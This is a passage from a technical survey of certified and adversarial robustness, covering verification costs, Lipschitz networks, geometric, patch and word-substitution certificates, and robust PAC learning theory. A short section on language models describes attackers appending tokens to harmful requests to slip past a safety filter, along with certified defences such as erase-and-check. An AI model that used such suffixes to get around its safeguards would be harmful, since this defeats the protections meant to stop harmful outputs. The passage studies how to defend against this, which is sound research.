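Time spent verifying an adversarially trained network could be almost entirely wasted. Mao and colleagues' PGD network still classified 7,241 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly under attack at 2/255. They tried the verifier on ten images, and it ran for 1,000 seconds on each without finding a proof. If it did the same on all 7,241, the run would take 84 days.

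### Limits on faster verification

Exact verification is NP-hard in general. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) examines whether it becomes easier when the network has few inputs.

A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear on each one. A brute-force verifier can list the regions and check each separately. With d inputs and one hidden layer of n neurons, there are at most about nᵈ regions. For five inputs and 1,000 neurons, this limit is about 10¹⁵, and doubling the neurons multiplies it by 32.

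Froese and colleagues proved that brute force is essentially the best possible method if the exponential time hypothesis is true. Their proof turns the search for a clique, a set of points in a graph that are all connected to each other, into a verification problem whose number of inputs grows in proportion to the size of the clique. Under the hypothesis, finding a clique of size k among n points takes time that grows roughly like n to a power proportional to k, so verification must be similarly slow.

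In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the hypothesis that this argument relies on. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Computational Complexity lists the clique bound among the results that relied on the hypothesis. The argument therefore no longer rules out a verifier that beats brute force on networks with few inputs, but nobody has used the refutations to find one.

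The NP-hardness proofs do not depend on the hypothesis, so they still hold. Froese and colleagues also have evidence, based on a separate conjecture that is still open, that the exponent of n must grow with d, though perhaps more slowly than it does for brute force.

### Prediction

Adversarially trained and IBP-trained networks need one forward pass per prediction, the same as an undefended network. If the defender also wants a proof for each new input, interval bounds add only about two passes, but they certify very few inputs for networks trained with methods such as MTL-IBP. The full verifier takes 47 seconds per input on average.

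For smoothing, suppose a GPU classifies 1,000 noisy copies of an image per second. Cohen and colleagues' certificate uses 100,000 copies per image, so certifying one image takes 100 seconds and certifying the CIFAR-10 test set takes 11.6 days. A prediction without a certificate takes 0.1 seconds with 100 copies or 10 seconds with 10,000. If the defender uses a diffusion denoiser, every copy must also pass through it, which adds to these times.

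The noisy copies are independent, so several GPUs can share them, which reduces the running time but not the total computation. The total grows only in proportion to the computation needed for one forward pass, which isn't guaranteed for branch and bound.

### Lipschitz-bounded networks

Some networks can certify each prediction with almost no extra computation. Their design guarantees that the margin's Lipschitz constant is at most some known K, so the certified radius is the margin divided by K, as in the check described earlier. The defender runs the network once and does one division, with no sampling or search.

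A useful value of K is hard to find. Froese and colleagues prove that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. An upper bound is easy to get, because *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves that a network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. However, Han and Kim note that such global bounds are typically too loose to be useful for ordinary networks.

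Suppose, for example, that one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so their true Lipschitz constant is 1. But each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4. With 32 such layers the product is about 4.3 billion, and the certified radius is too small by the same factor.

Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem. A matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW is the identity matrix, and then

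‖W(x − y)‖² = (x − y)ᵀWᵀW(x − y) = ‖x − y‖².

An orthogonal layer preserves all Euclidean distances, as a rotation does. Any number of orthogonal layers composed together therefore has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, and the product bound is exact. The nonlinear units between the layers can still make the bound somewhat loose.

In the two-ReLU network from the earlier sections, the first layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Its weight matrix is √2 times an orthogonal matrix, so it multiplies distances by √2. The ReLUs never increase distances, and adding their two outputs has a Lipschitz constant of √2. The product of the layers' constants is therefore 2, and dividing the margin of 2.5 at (0, 0) by 2 gives a certified ℓ2 radius of 1.25, which is exactly the distance to the nearest mistake.

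### How LipNeXt trains orthogonal layers

Keeping large matrices orthogonal during training takes a lot of computation, because an ordinary gradient step makes them slightly non-orthogonal. Earlier methods computed each orthogonal matrix from unconstrained weights, often using matrix inversions or Fourier transforms. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) found a method that needs less computation and used it to train networks with one to two billion parameters.

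They update each matrix by multiplying it by exp(A), where A is a small matrix computed from the gradient whose transpose is −A. The exponential of such a matrix is always orthogonal, so the product is orthogonal too. Computing the exponential exactly would be slow, but large networks train with small steps, so

I + A + A²/2

is usually close enough. Larger steps use one or two more terms. The small errors accumulate, so after each pass through the data the method replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

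The other parts of the network also keep the constant at 1. LipNeXt combines information from neighbouring parts of an image by shifting some values by one position, which changes their order but not their size. Its nonlinear unit takes the absolute value of three quarters of the coordinates and leaves the rest unchanged, which cannot increase distances.

The best LipNeXt network trained on CIFAR-10 with extra images from a diffusion model had 92.7% clean accuracy. It certified 81.7% of test images at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. Without the extra images, increasing the network from 64 million to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%.

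### Which methods reach ImageNet

Adversarial training works on ImageNet but takes M + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. Smoothing also works on ImageNet because it only needs the network's predictions. Han and Kim note that verifying ReLU networks is much harder at this scale because they have many unstable neurons. The largest dataset in Kaulen and colleagues' experiments was Tiny ImageNet.

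The table compares LipNeXt with two earlier Lipschitz-bounded networks on ImageNet. Each cell in the last two columns gives clean and certified accuracy. Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt model for each ℓ2 radius. The times are for a machine with eight H100s.

| Network | Parameters | Minutes per pass through the data | ℓ2 radius 36/255 | ℓ2 radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 5.3 | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
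| BRONet | 86 million | 10.5 | 49.3% / 37.6% | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 8.9 | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 17.8 | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

The one-billion-parameter LipNeXt trains faster than BRONet despite having about twelve times as many parameters, partly because it can use low-precision arithmetic, which BRONet's Fourier transforms prevent. LipNeXt's advantage in accuracy is less clear. With extra training images, BRONet reaches 40.7% certified accuracy at radius 36/255, half a point less than the largest LipNeXt without them. Doubling LipNeXt's size added about one point of certified accuracy at each radius.

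Smoothing certifies more ImageNet images than LipNeXt at the same ℓ2 radius. At a radius of 1, LipNeXt certifies 22.4%, while Cohen and colleagues certified 37.0% with smoothing in 2019, and Carlini and colleagues later certified 54.3% by adding a diffusion denoiser. At 36/255, or about 0.14, LipNeXt certifies 41.2%. Cohen and colleagues' method must certify at least 49% at that radius, because it certifies 49% at the larger radius of 0.5.

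LipNeXt certifies an image in one pass instead of the 100,000 that smoothing needs, and its certificate, unlike smoothing's, has no sampling error. At 1,000 noisy copies per second, smoothing would take 58 days to certify ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Hu and colleagues note that this amount of computation has limited most smoothing experiments to at most 1,000 images.

The ImageNet results for adversarial training are not comparable with LipNeXt's. The leading models on RobustBench defend against perturbations within an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, which can have a Euclidean length of up to 6.09, far larger than either of LipNeXt's radii.

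## Which kinds of perturbation can each defence handle?

Adversarial training can use any perturbation set for which the defender has a good attack. A certificate needs a set that the defender can enclose in bounds or match with noise. Norm balls suit both approaches, but many realistic changes don't fit inside a small norm ball. For example, rotating a photograph by a few degrees leaves it recognisable but changes many of its pixels a lot.

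### Rotations and other geometric changes

A rotation has only one parameter, the angle, but it moves almost every pixel. Rotated pixels rarely land on the grid, so software interpolates each new value as a weighted average of nearby original pixels. As the angle changes, each pixel's value follows its own irregular curve. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) contrasts rotations with ℓ∞ changes and patches, for which a simple formula describes the set of possible inputs.

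A defender could find the lowest and highest value that each pixel reaches and apply interval bounds to the resulting box. But the box also contains images that no rotation produces, such as one in which a pixel has its value at −10° and its neighbour has its value at +10°. DeepG, which Balunović and colleagues introduced in 2019, keeps the pixels linked by bounding each one between two straight lines that depend on the angle. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe its three steps:

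1. Compute the pixel's value at some sampled angles, then fit one line just below these values and another just above them.
2. Bound how fast the gap between the pixel and each line can change with the angle.
3. Measure the gap on a fine grid of angles, and shift each line outwards to allow for what might happen between grid points.

For example, suppose the grid points are 0.1° apart and the gap changes by at most 0.5 per degree. Every angle is within 0.05° of a grid point, so a shift of 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 is enough. A verifier such as CROWN can then carry the lines through the network.

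The defender can also split the range of angles and verify each piece separately. Twenty pieces of 1° cover all rotations of up to 10° in either direction. By contrast, halving every coordinate's range in an ℓ∞ ball around a CIFAR-10 image would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces.

The network correctly classified 74% of 100 CIFAR-10 images. DeepG certified 65% of the images against rotations of up to 10° and took 2,390 seconds per image. Super-DeepG, the 2026 version, replaces DeepG's iterative calculations with formulas that a GPU can evaluate in parallel. It certified the same 65% in 1.9 seconds per image, but some of the speed-up comes from the hardware because DeepG ran on an ordinary processor.

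This test used a network trained with PGD and data augmentation. Verifiers can rarely certify sizeable PGD-trained networks over ℓ∞ balls, so having only one parameter to split makes a large difference.

*Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) applies certified training to these transformations. Each training step picks a random angle, computes interval bounds for a narrow range around it, and minimises the usual mixture of clean loss and bounded loss. For rotations of up to 10° on CIFAR-10, the resulting network had 80.5% clean accuracy, compared with 71.2% for the PGD-trained one. Both had 65% certified accuracy on the same 100 images. Certified training improved clean accuracy here, whereas it usually lowers it for ℓ∞ balls. But for a combination of small changes in scale, angle, contrast and brightness, it gave lower clean accuracy than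 PGD training (71.3% compared with 73.2%).

The interval verifier for these networks is fast but loose, so it has to split the range of angles very finely. It needed pieces of 0.0002°, or 100,000 per image, to certify 63.2% of the test images. On the PGD-trained network, it never certified more than 23%, however small the pieces.

### Smoothing over a transformation

Randomized smoothing can handle some transformations by randomising their parameters. For brightness, the defender adds the same random amount to every pixel of an image. The defender classifies many copies made this way and takes a vote. Adding 0.1 to every pixel and then 0.2 is the same as adding 0.3, so an attacker who changes the brightness only shifts the distribution of the noise. The earlier Gaussian proof therefore applies to this single parameter.

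*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) used this method to certify 70.0% of 500 ImageNet images against brightness changes of up to 40%, ignoring the limits on pixel values. An undefended network fell to 18.4% accuracy under attack.

Rotations don't combine exactly, because rotating an image by 15° twice interpolates it twice, and the result differs slightly from a single 30° rotation. TSS therefore returns to Gaussian noise on the pixels. It rotates the image to many sampled angles, certifies an ℓ2 radius around each rotated image, and proves that every rotation in between lies within that radius of a sampled one. The last step uses a fine grid and a bound on the rate of change, as DeepG does.

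Adversarial training doesn't require a geometric analysis of the perturbation, but it does require a good search for the worst case. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) found that following gradients is a poor way to find the worst rotation. With rotations of up to 30° and shifts of about 10% of the image width, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept 62.69% accuracy against 200 gradient steps, but only 20.13% against the worst of ten random tries and 2.80% against a grid of 775 combinations. Gradient steps got stuck because the loss had many low peaks and flat regions.

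Training on the worst of ten random transformations of each image took about six times as long as ordinary training. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy under the grid search from 31.42% to 52.76% without lowering clean accuracy. Training on a single random transformation per image reached only 32.90%, so most of the gain came from choosing the worst one.

The table compares the two approaches on ImageNet for rotations of up to 30° without shifts.

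| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, Engstrom and colleagues | 75.96% | 44.98% | – |
| Trained on the worst of ten | 76.14% | 61.06% | – |
| Undefended, Li and colleagues | 74.4% | 37.0% | – |
| TSS | 46.2% | 37.8% | 30.4% |

Engstrom and colleagues tried angles 2° apart, so they could have missed a successful attack at an angle in between. The image processing and attacks also differed, which may explain the gap between the two undefended networks. But TSS was less than one point more accurate under attack than an undefended network in the same tests. Its noise reduced clean accuracy so much that the defender gained little besides a proof.

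### Patches

A patch attack can change every pixel inside a small square to any value but can't touch the rest of the image. A sticker on a traffic sign is a physical example. The change is far too large for a useful norm-ball certificate, so certificates for patches rely on the untouched pixels.

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, classify an image many times, each time showing the network only a narrow column of pixels, and take a vote. For columns b pixels wide and a patch m pixels wide, the patch can touch at most

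Δ = m + b − 1

of the columns. Each of these can take a vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up, so the prediction is safe if the winner leads by more than 2Δ votes. An ImageNet image has 224 columns, counting those that wrap around the edge. With b = 19 and m = 32, Δ is 50, and the winner must lead by more than 100 votes. There is no sampling error, because the defender classifies every column.

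A vision transformer, a type of network that can skip the hidden parts of an image, had 73.2% clean accuracy using visible columns 37 pixels wide. It certified 38.2% of ImageNet images against patches covering 2% of the image.

PatchCleanser, by Xiang and colleagues, hides a small part of the image and keeps the rest. It uses a set of masks large enough that at least one of them completely covers the patch, wherever it is. The certificate requires the network to classify the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. It works as follows:

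- **The covering mask gives the right answer.** It removes the patch, so the masked image is the same as a masked clean image. Adding any other mask doesn't change the answer.
- **A mask that gives a wrong answer exposes itself.** When the defender adds the covering mask to it, the patch disappears and the answer becomes correct.

PatchCleanser first tries each mask alone. If the answers disagree, it looks for a minority answer that stays the same whichever second mask it adds. Only the right answer can pass this test. If none passes, the majority answer must be right, and PatchCleanser returns it.

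*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that PatchCleanser, using a vision transformer, certified 62.1% of ImageNet images against patches covering 2% of the image. Its clean accuracy was 83.9%, less than one percentage point below the undefended network's. A defence can therefore be certified against patches with very little loss of clean accuracy.

Lyu and colleagues report 75.5% for their own method, which uses only one round of masks. Each possible patch lies under six masks, and if exactly six masked images agree on a class, the method returns that class. But the patch is still visible in the other masked images, and a proof has to allow for any answer on those. If one of them also gives the right class, seven images agree, and the method instead returns the majority class, which may be wrong. The published rule therefore doesn't justify counting the 75.5% as certified accuracy.

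Masking parts of an image causes problems when the class depends on a small detail. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026), PatchCleanser certified only 4.8% of 2,000 traffic-sign images when the network was trained in the ordinary way. A mask over the centre could hide the digits that distinguish one speed limit from another. Training on images hidden by random pairs of masks raised certified accuracy to 60.0% but lowered clean accuracy with the defence from 96.1% to 93.7%.

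This training never runs an attack. Adversarial training would optimise the patch's contents against the current network and place the patch in various positions, since the attacker can choose both. Saxena and colleagues used this kind of attack for testing, and their defended network kept 85.7% accuracy. But the attack targeted the network without its masks, so an attack designed for the whole defence might reduce accuracy further. Salman and colleagues note that stronger adaptive attacks have already broken several uncertified patch defences.

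PatchCleanser's certificate also assumes that the defender starts from a clean image. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that PatchCleanser can never certify a successfully attacked version of a certified image. Certification would require the prediction on every masked version to match the prediction on the unmasked image, but the mask that covers the patch restores the original prediction. Their method, MRCert, uses up to four masks and can certify the recovered label for an attacked image. It did so for 35.1% of ImageNet images with patches 16 pixels wide. The guarantee assumes that the image contains at most one adversarial patch.

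### Word substitutions

For text, a common perturbation set lets the attacker replace each word with one from a fixed list of synonyms. In 2019, Jia et al. and Huang et al. each applied interval bounds to the vectors of numbers that networks use to represent words.

In this example, a classifier adds up the scores of the words in the review "dull film, weak acting" and calls the review negative if the total is more than zero. For simplicity, each word has a single number instead of a vector, and "acting" has no synonyms and a score of 0.

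| Word | Allowed words and their scores | Range |
|---|---|---|
| dull | dull 0.8, slow 0.5, flat 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| film | film 0.1, movie 0.1, picture 0 | 0 to 0.1 |
| weak | weak 0.7, poor 0.9, thin 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.9 |

There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible reviews. The three ranges together form one box. Adding their lower ends and adding their upper ends shows that the total always lies between 0.9 and 1.8, so all 27 reviews are negative. With 20 replaceable words, there would be 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) possible reviews, but still only one box of 20 ranges to propagate.

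Real word vectors have many coordinates, and the box around a set of synonyms contains points that belong to no word. Suppose that three synonyms have the vectors (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). Each vector's coordinates add up to 1, but the box contains points whose coordinates add up to anything from 0 to 2. If the first layer processes each word separately, the defender can avoid this error by passing each synonym through that layer and then taking the range of each output.

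For text, adversarial training has to search the possible sentences. Words are discrete, so PGD can't move gradually from one to another, but an attack can replace words one at a time and keep the replacements that raise the loss. The same approach works for changes that are hard to enclose in a box, such as rewriting a whole sentence, as long as some procedure can produce them.

Jia and colleagues reported that interval training gave 75% accuracy on IMDB film reviews with adversarially chosen word substitutions. Ordinary training gave 8%, and adding randomly altered reviews to the training data gave 35%. The last method did not search for the most damaging substitutions, so the comparison understates what adversarial training could achieve.

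### Learned perturbation sets

Some changes, such as a shift in lighting, have no convenient formula, but a defender can collect examples of them. Wong and Kolter proposed in 2020 to learn the perturbation set from pairs of original and altered images. They train a generator G that takes an image x and a short vector z and produces an altered image. The perturbation set is then

S(x) = { G(x, z) : ‖z‖₂ ≤ ε }.

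The generator G lets the defender represent an unfamiliar kind of change as an ℓ2 ball of values of its input z instead of a ball of images. Adversarial training can then run PGD on z and train on the images that G produces. For a certificate, the defender can add Gaussian noise to z and apply the smoothing theorem to the generator and classifier together.

The certificate covers only images that G can produce. If a real change in lighting produces an image even slightly different from all of these, the proof does not apply to it. Dai and Mittal classify this work as full knowledge, which is accurate only if the attacker's true perturbation set is the same as the learned one.

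A defender can allow for small errors in its model of the perturbation by certifying an extra ℓ2 ball around each transformed image. Li and colleagues did this for attackers who don't perform a rotation exactly. On CIFAR-10, they certified 61.4% of images against rotations of up to 30° combined with brightness changes of up to 20%. Allowing an additional ℓ2 change of 0.05 lowered this to 55.2%.

### Several perturbation types at once

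Robustness to one kind of change often doesn't carry over to another. Engstrom and colleagues tested ℓ∞-trained networks on their grid of rotations and shifts. On CIFAR-10, they had 6.02% accuracy, hardly better than the 2.80% of an ordinary network. On MNIST, they did much worse than an ordinary network, with 1.20% accuracy compared with 26.02%.

If the attacker can choose between two perturbation sets, the full set is their union, and

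worst-case loss over the union = the larger of the two worst-case losses.

Tramèr and Boneh studied two ways to train against a union of perturbation types. Maximum training runs every attack and trains on the example with the highest loss. Average training uses the examples from all the attacks and averages their losses. If an ℓ∞ attack gives a loss of 0.2 and a rotation gives 1.0, maximum training uses 1.0 and average training uses 0.6. Maximum training uses the worst-case loss over the whole union if each attack finds its own worst case. With average training, the model also keeps learning from the weaker attack.

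Both methods run every attack, so the computation grows with the number of perturbation types. Tramèr and Boneh found that networks trained this way were less robust to each type than networks trained on that type alone. Maini and colleagues later merged the attacks into a single PGD attack that, at each step, uses the norm whose update raises the loss most.

To certify a network against a union of perturbation sets, the defender verifies each set separately and accepts an input only if every proof succeeds. This is straightforward in principle, but certified accuracy can drop sharply. If a network has 70% certified accuracy for rotations and 60% for patches, its certified accuracy for the union could be anywhere from 30% to 60%, depending on how much the two groups of certified images overlap.

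Interval bounds can cover a union of several norm balls in one calculation. For a first-layer neuron with weights w₁, …, w_d, the interval around the weighted sum has a half-width of ε Σ|wᵢ| for an ℓ∞ ball and ε √(Σwᵢ²) for an ℓ2 ball, and the larger of the two covers both balls. In the two-ReLU network from the earlier sections, an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5 gives each sum a half-width of 1, and an ℓ2 radius of 0.8 gives 1.13. The margin over the union is therefore at least 2.5 − 2 × 1.13 = 0.24.

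Multi-norm certified training can minimise the training loss computed from such a combined bound. In a larger network, one norm may give the wider range for some neurons and the other norm for others, so the combined box can be looser than the box for either norm alone.

An attacker who can apply several changes to the same image is stronger than one who must choose a single change. Engstrom and colleagues found that combining ℓ∞ changes with rotations and shifts lowered accuracy by roughly the sum of the separate drops. A certificate against the combination also covers each change alone, since the attacker can set the others to zero. For TSS on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 63.6% against rotations of up to 30° and only about two points lower when brightness changes were added.

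### Language models

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Adversarial training can search for damaging token changes directly, but this is slow because each candidate needs another run of a large model. Applying PGD to the vectors that represent the tokens is faster. However, the altered vectors usually match no real token, so the model trains on inputs that nobody can type. Real token replacements may also lie outside the ball that PGD searches.

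Certificates need a limit on how many tokens the attacker can change. One method resembles the vote over image columns. Suppose that a classifier decides whether a 100-token message is harmful by looking at ten randomly chosen tokens at a time and taking a vote. If the attacker replaces r tokens, the share of samples that contain none of them is

(90/100) × (89/99) × … × ((91 − r)/(101 − r)).

Replacing one token affects 10% of the samples, and replacing six affects about 48%. As with columns, the winner's lead must exceed twice the affected share. Even a unanimous vote therefore tolerates at most six replacements, because seven would affect 53% of the samples. The classifier must also recognise harmful messages from a tenth of their tokens.

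Erase-and-check, which Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues proposed in 2023, is closer to PatchCleanser. If the attacker can add up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request, the defender runs a safety filter on the full message and on the 20 versions made by erasing its last 1 to 20 tokens. One of these 21 versions is the original request, so if the filter flags that request, the message is blocked whichever tokens the attacker added. But a harmless message is also blocked if the filter flags any shortened version of it.

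The number of checks grows quickly when the attacker can add tokens anywhere in the message. If a 120-token message may include up to three added tokens, the defender has to check 288,101 versions of it.

These certified sets contain many texts but only a tiny fraction of what a user can type. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible 100-token messages, and only about 10³⁹ of them differ from a given one in at most six tokens. Users can also rephrase a request completely, switch languages or spread it over a long conversation. Cullen and colleagues call for more certificates based on edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. Such certificates would cover more kinds of small edits, but not complete rewordings, which can change almost every token while keeping the meaning.

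## In theory, is querying the attack as good as knowing its form?

In general, it isn't. For some sets of classifiers, a learner who knows the perturbation sets needs only a modest number of training examples, but no fixed number of queries is enough for a learner who can only query the attack, even if the attack finds an adversarial example whenever one exists. The proof comes from learning theory, which studies how many examples a learner needs when it knows nothing about the data in advance.

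### Counting examples and mistakes

In PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the learner starts with a class, which is a set of classifiers, and sees training examples drawn at random from an unknown distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must produce a classifier whose error is at most ε above that of the best classifier in the class. Robust PAC learning replaces the error with the robust error, the probability that a new input's perturbation set contains an altered version that the classifier gets wrong. The results below are for two labels, positive and negative.

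Thresholds on a line are a simple class of classifiers. A classifier with threshold t labels every point up to t positive and every point beyond it negative.

The VC dimension d of a class is the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. Thresholds have VC dimension 1, because they can give a single point either label but can't make the left of two points negative and the right one positive. If some classifier in the class makes no errors, ordinary learning needs a number of examples proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/ε.

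The Littlestone dimension, L, applies to a harder task, in which an opponent chooses the examples and presents them one at a time. L is the most mistakes the opponent can force on the best possible learner if some classifier in the class must agree with all the labels. With 1,024 possible thresholds, the opponent can always ask about the middle of the remaining range and declare the learner's answer wrong. Each mistake halves the range, so L = 10. If the threshold can be any real number, the halving can go on forever, so L is infinite.

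### Learning with known perturbation sets

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (2019) that a learner who knows the perturbation sets, whatever their shape, can robustly learn any class with finite VC dimension. However, the learner may have to produce a classifier from outside the class (improper learning).

Robust empirical risk minimisation chooses the classifier in the class that makes the fewest robust errors on the training examples. Adversarial training approximates this. Robust empirical risk minimisation can fail even when the class has VC dimension 1.

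One piece of the 2019 counterexample uses 300 positive inputs whose perturbation sets don't overlap. For every choice of 100 of these sets, the class contains a classifier that labels exactly one altered input in each chosen set negative. No two of these classifiers label the same altered input negative.

Suppose only 200 of the inputs can occur in the data, and the learner has seen 100 of them. It can choose a classifier with no weak spots on those 100, but the weak spots must then be among the other 200 inputs, and the learner can't tell which half of these can occur in the data. On average, half of the weak spots, or 50, fall on inputs that can, so the robust error is 25%. However many training examples the learner has, it fails in the same way on a large enough version of this problem.

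At most one of any three classifiers is wrong at any altered input, so their majority vote is always right. However, the vote isn't in the class.

Such classes are contrived. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that a single classifier from the class is enough if the collection of regions near the decision boundaries also has finite VC dimension. They believe this condition holds for most natural cases, including linear classifiers with norm balls.

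### Why a vote works

The 2019 proof combined many robustly trained classifiers by boosting, which trains each new classifier on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. Its bound on the number of examples could grow exponentially with d.

Two papers removed this exponential growth. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) and *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) proved that robust learning needs only a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning when some classifier in the class has no robust errors. Hanneke and Shaeiri also proved this for classes in which every classifier has robust errors.

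The method trains one classifier from the class on each of the 2ᵐ subsets of the m training examples and takes a majority vote. If some classifier in the class is robust on all m examples, then each trained classifier can be robust on its whole subset.

To estimate the error on new inputs, leave out each example in turn and hold the vote among classifiers trained on the rest. Call an example hard if this vote gets some altered version of it wrong, and pick one such version. With q hard examples, the proof goes as follows:

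1. Half of all subsets leave out a given hard example, and at least half of the classifiers trained on those subsets are wrong at its altered version. At least a quarter of all the classifiers are therefore wrong there.
2. On average, then, a classifier is wrong at q/4 or more of the q altered inputs. This is possible only if at least 1/16 of the classifiers are wrong at q/5 or more of them.
3. Because the VC dimension is d, the class can label the q altered inputs in at most (eq/d)ᵈ ways when q is at least d, where e ≈ 2.718. At least one pattern with q/5 or more errors must therefore come from a share of at least 1/(16(eq/d)ᵈ) of the subsets.
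4. No classifier is wrong at an altered version of an example in its own training subset. Every subset that produces this pattern must therefore leave out the same q/5 or more examples, and at most a share 2^(−q/5) of all subsets do so.

Steps 3 and 4 require 2^(q/5) ≤ 16(eq/d)ᵈ, which is false once q reaches 60d. So at most 60d of the m examples are hard, and the expected robust error on a new input is at most about 60d/m. For thresholds, 6,000 examples reduce this bound to about 1%, whatever the perturbation sets are.

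Training 2ᵐ classifiers is infeasible, but a random sample of subsets is enough. Montasser uses a similar vote and shows that the number of training runs only has to grow with the dual VC dimension d*, which is the VC dimension with the roles of inputs and classifiers swapped. For linear classifiers d* equals d, but it can be as high as 2^(d+1) − 1. He also proves that some classes require about d* runs, however many examples the learner has, whereas in ordinary learning a vote of three classifiers is enough.

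### Learning from a perfect attack

In this proof, the learner needs to know the perturbation sets only to find classifiers that are robust on given examples. A learner who can query a good enough attack may be able to find such classifiers too.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) studied this question in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, using a perfect attack oracle. The learner submits a classifier and a labelled example. The oracle either returns an altered input that the classifier gets wrong or correctly reports that the perturbation set contains none. In the terms used earlier, this is a perturbation function P that always finds a misclassified input if one exists.

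Their simplest algorithm, CycleRobust, goes through the training examples repeatedly and queries the oracle about each one. Whenever the oracle returns an altered input, the learner updates its classifier on that input and the correct label. The algorithm stops after a complete pass with no successful attacks.

Every successful attack counts as a mistake in the game that defines the Littlestone dimension, L. If some classifier in the class is robust on all the training examples, a suitable learner makes at most L mistakes, so CycleRobust finishes within L + 1 passes. For a class of 1,024 thresholds, L is 10, so CycleRobust makes at most 66,000 queries on 6,000 training examples.

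CycleRobust can also train the classifiers used in a vote. The number of training examples then depends on d and d* but not on L, although the number of queries still grows in proportion to L. In the 2021 version of this method, the query count could also grow exponentially with d and d*, but Montasser points out that his new result reduces this to polynomial growth.

### The hidden threshold

Montasser and colleagues also proved that the number of queries must depend on more than the VC dimension. One example uses points on a line, numbered from 1 to 1,025. The data contain only point 1, which is positive, and point 1,025, which is negative. The attacker can turn point 1 into any point up to some hidden number t, and point 1,025 into any point beyond t.

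A learner who knows the perturbation sets can determine t from them immediately. Without this knowledge, the learner has to find t exactly, because any other threshold misclassifies an altered version of one of the two inputs, giving a robust error of at least 50%. More training examples don't help, since they only repeat the same two points.

If the learner asks for an attack on point 1, the oracle returns the first point that the classifier labels negative, provided the attacker can reach it, and otherwise reports that the classifier is robust there. From either answer, the learner finds out only which side of that first negative point t is on. Asking for an attack on point 1,025 gives no more information. With k queries, the learner can distinguish at most 2ᵏ values of t, so identifying t among 1,024 possible values requires at least ten queries, and binary search needs only ten. The lower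 bound in the published theorem is half as large but still grows with the logarithm of the number of thresholds.

On the whole line, the attacker can use more than 2ᵏ points for any fixed budget of k queries, so no fixed number of queries is enough for the class of all thresholds. Yet the class has a VC dimension of only 1, and a learner who knows the sets needs about 6,000 examples for a 1% error. Montasser and colleagues prove that a learner who can query a perfect attack can robustly learn a class if and only if the class has finite Littlestone dimension.

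The gap between knowing the sets and querying the attack is therefore unavoidable when the perturbation sets can be anything. Its exact size is unknown for most classes. The general lower bound on queries grows like log log L, while the known algorithms use a number of queries proportional to L. If L is 65,536, log₂ log₂ L is 4.

Partial knowledge of the perturbation sets can close the gap. Suppose the learner knows that the attacker can move every input by the same distance r in either direction, but doesn't know r. If any threshold is robust on the training examples, the one halfway between the last positive example and the first negative one is too, so the learner needs no queries. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) describes earlier results in which a perfect attack is enough under assumptions about the class or the perturbation sets, such as that the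 possible sets are nested.

### Attacks that can miss

Practical attacks such as PGD are imperfect oracles because they can miss adversarial examples. Montasser and colleagues also give a learning algorithm for this case. It attacks the current classifier on fresh examples, updates it after every successful attack, and stops when enough attacks in a row have failed against the same classifier.

With 1,024 thresholds, the learner uses at most 11 classifiers, because it makes at most ten mistakes. If an attack succeeds against a classifier at least 1% of the time, the classifier has less than a 0.5% chance of surviving 537 attacks in a row. After at most about 5,900 attacks, the learner can therefore be 95% confident that the surviving classifier's error under this attack is below 1%.

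The guarantee assumes that some classifier in the class resists the attack completely and that the attack doesn't change over time. It covers only the attack used in training. For instance, an attack that always returned the unaltered input would never fool an accurate classifier, so resisting it would not be evidence of robustness.

Montasser and colleagues also noted in 2021 that adversarial training had no comparable guarantee, even against new attacks from the same PGD procedure. Their guarantee applies to a different algorithm, which they say may not be easy to implement.

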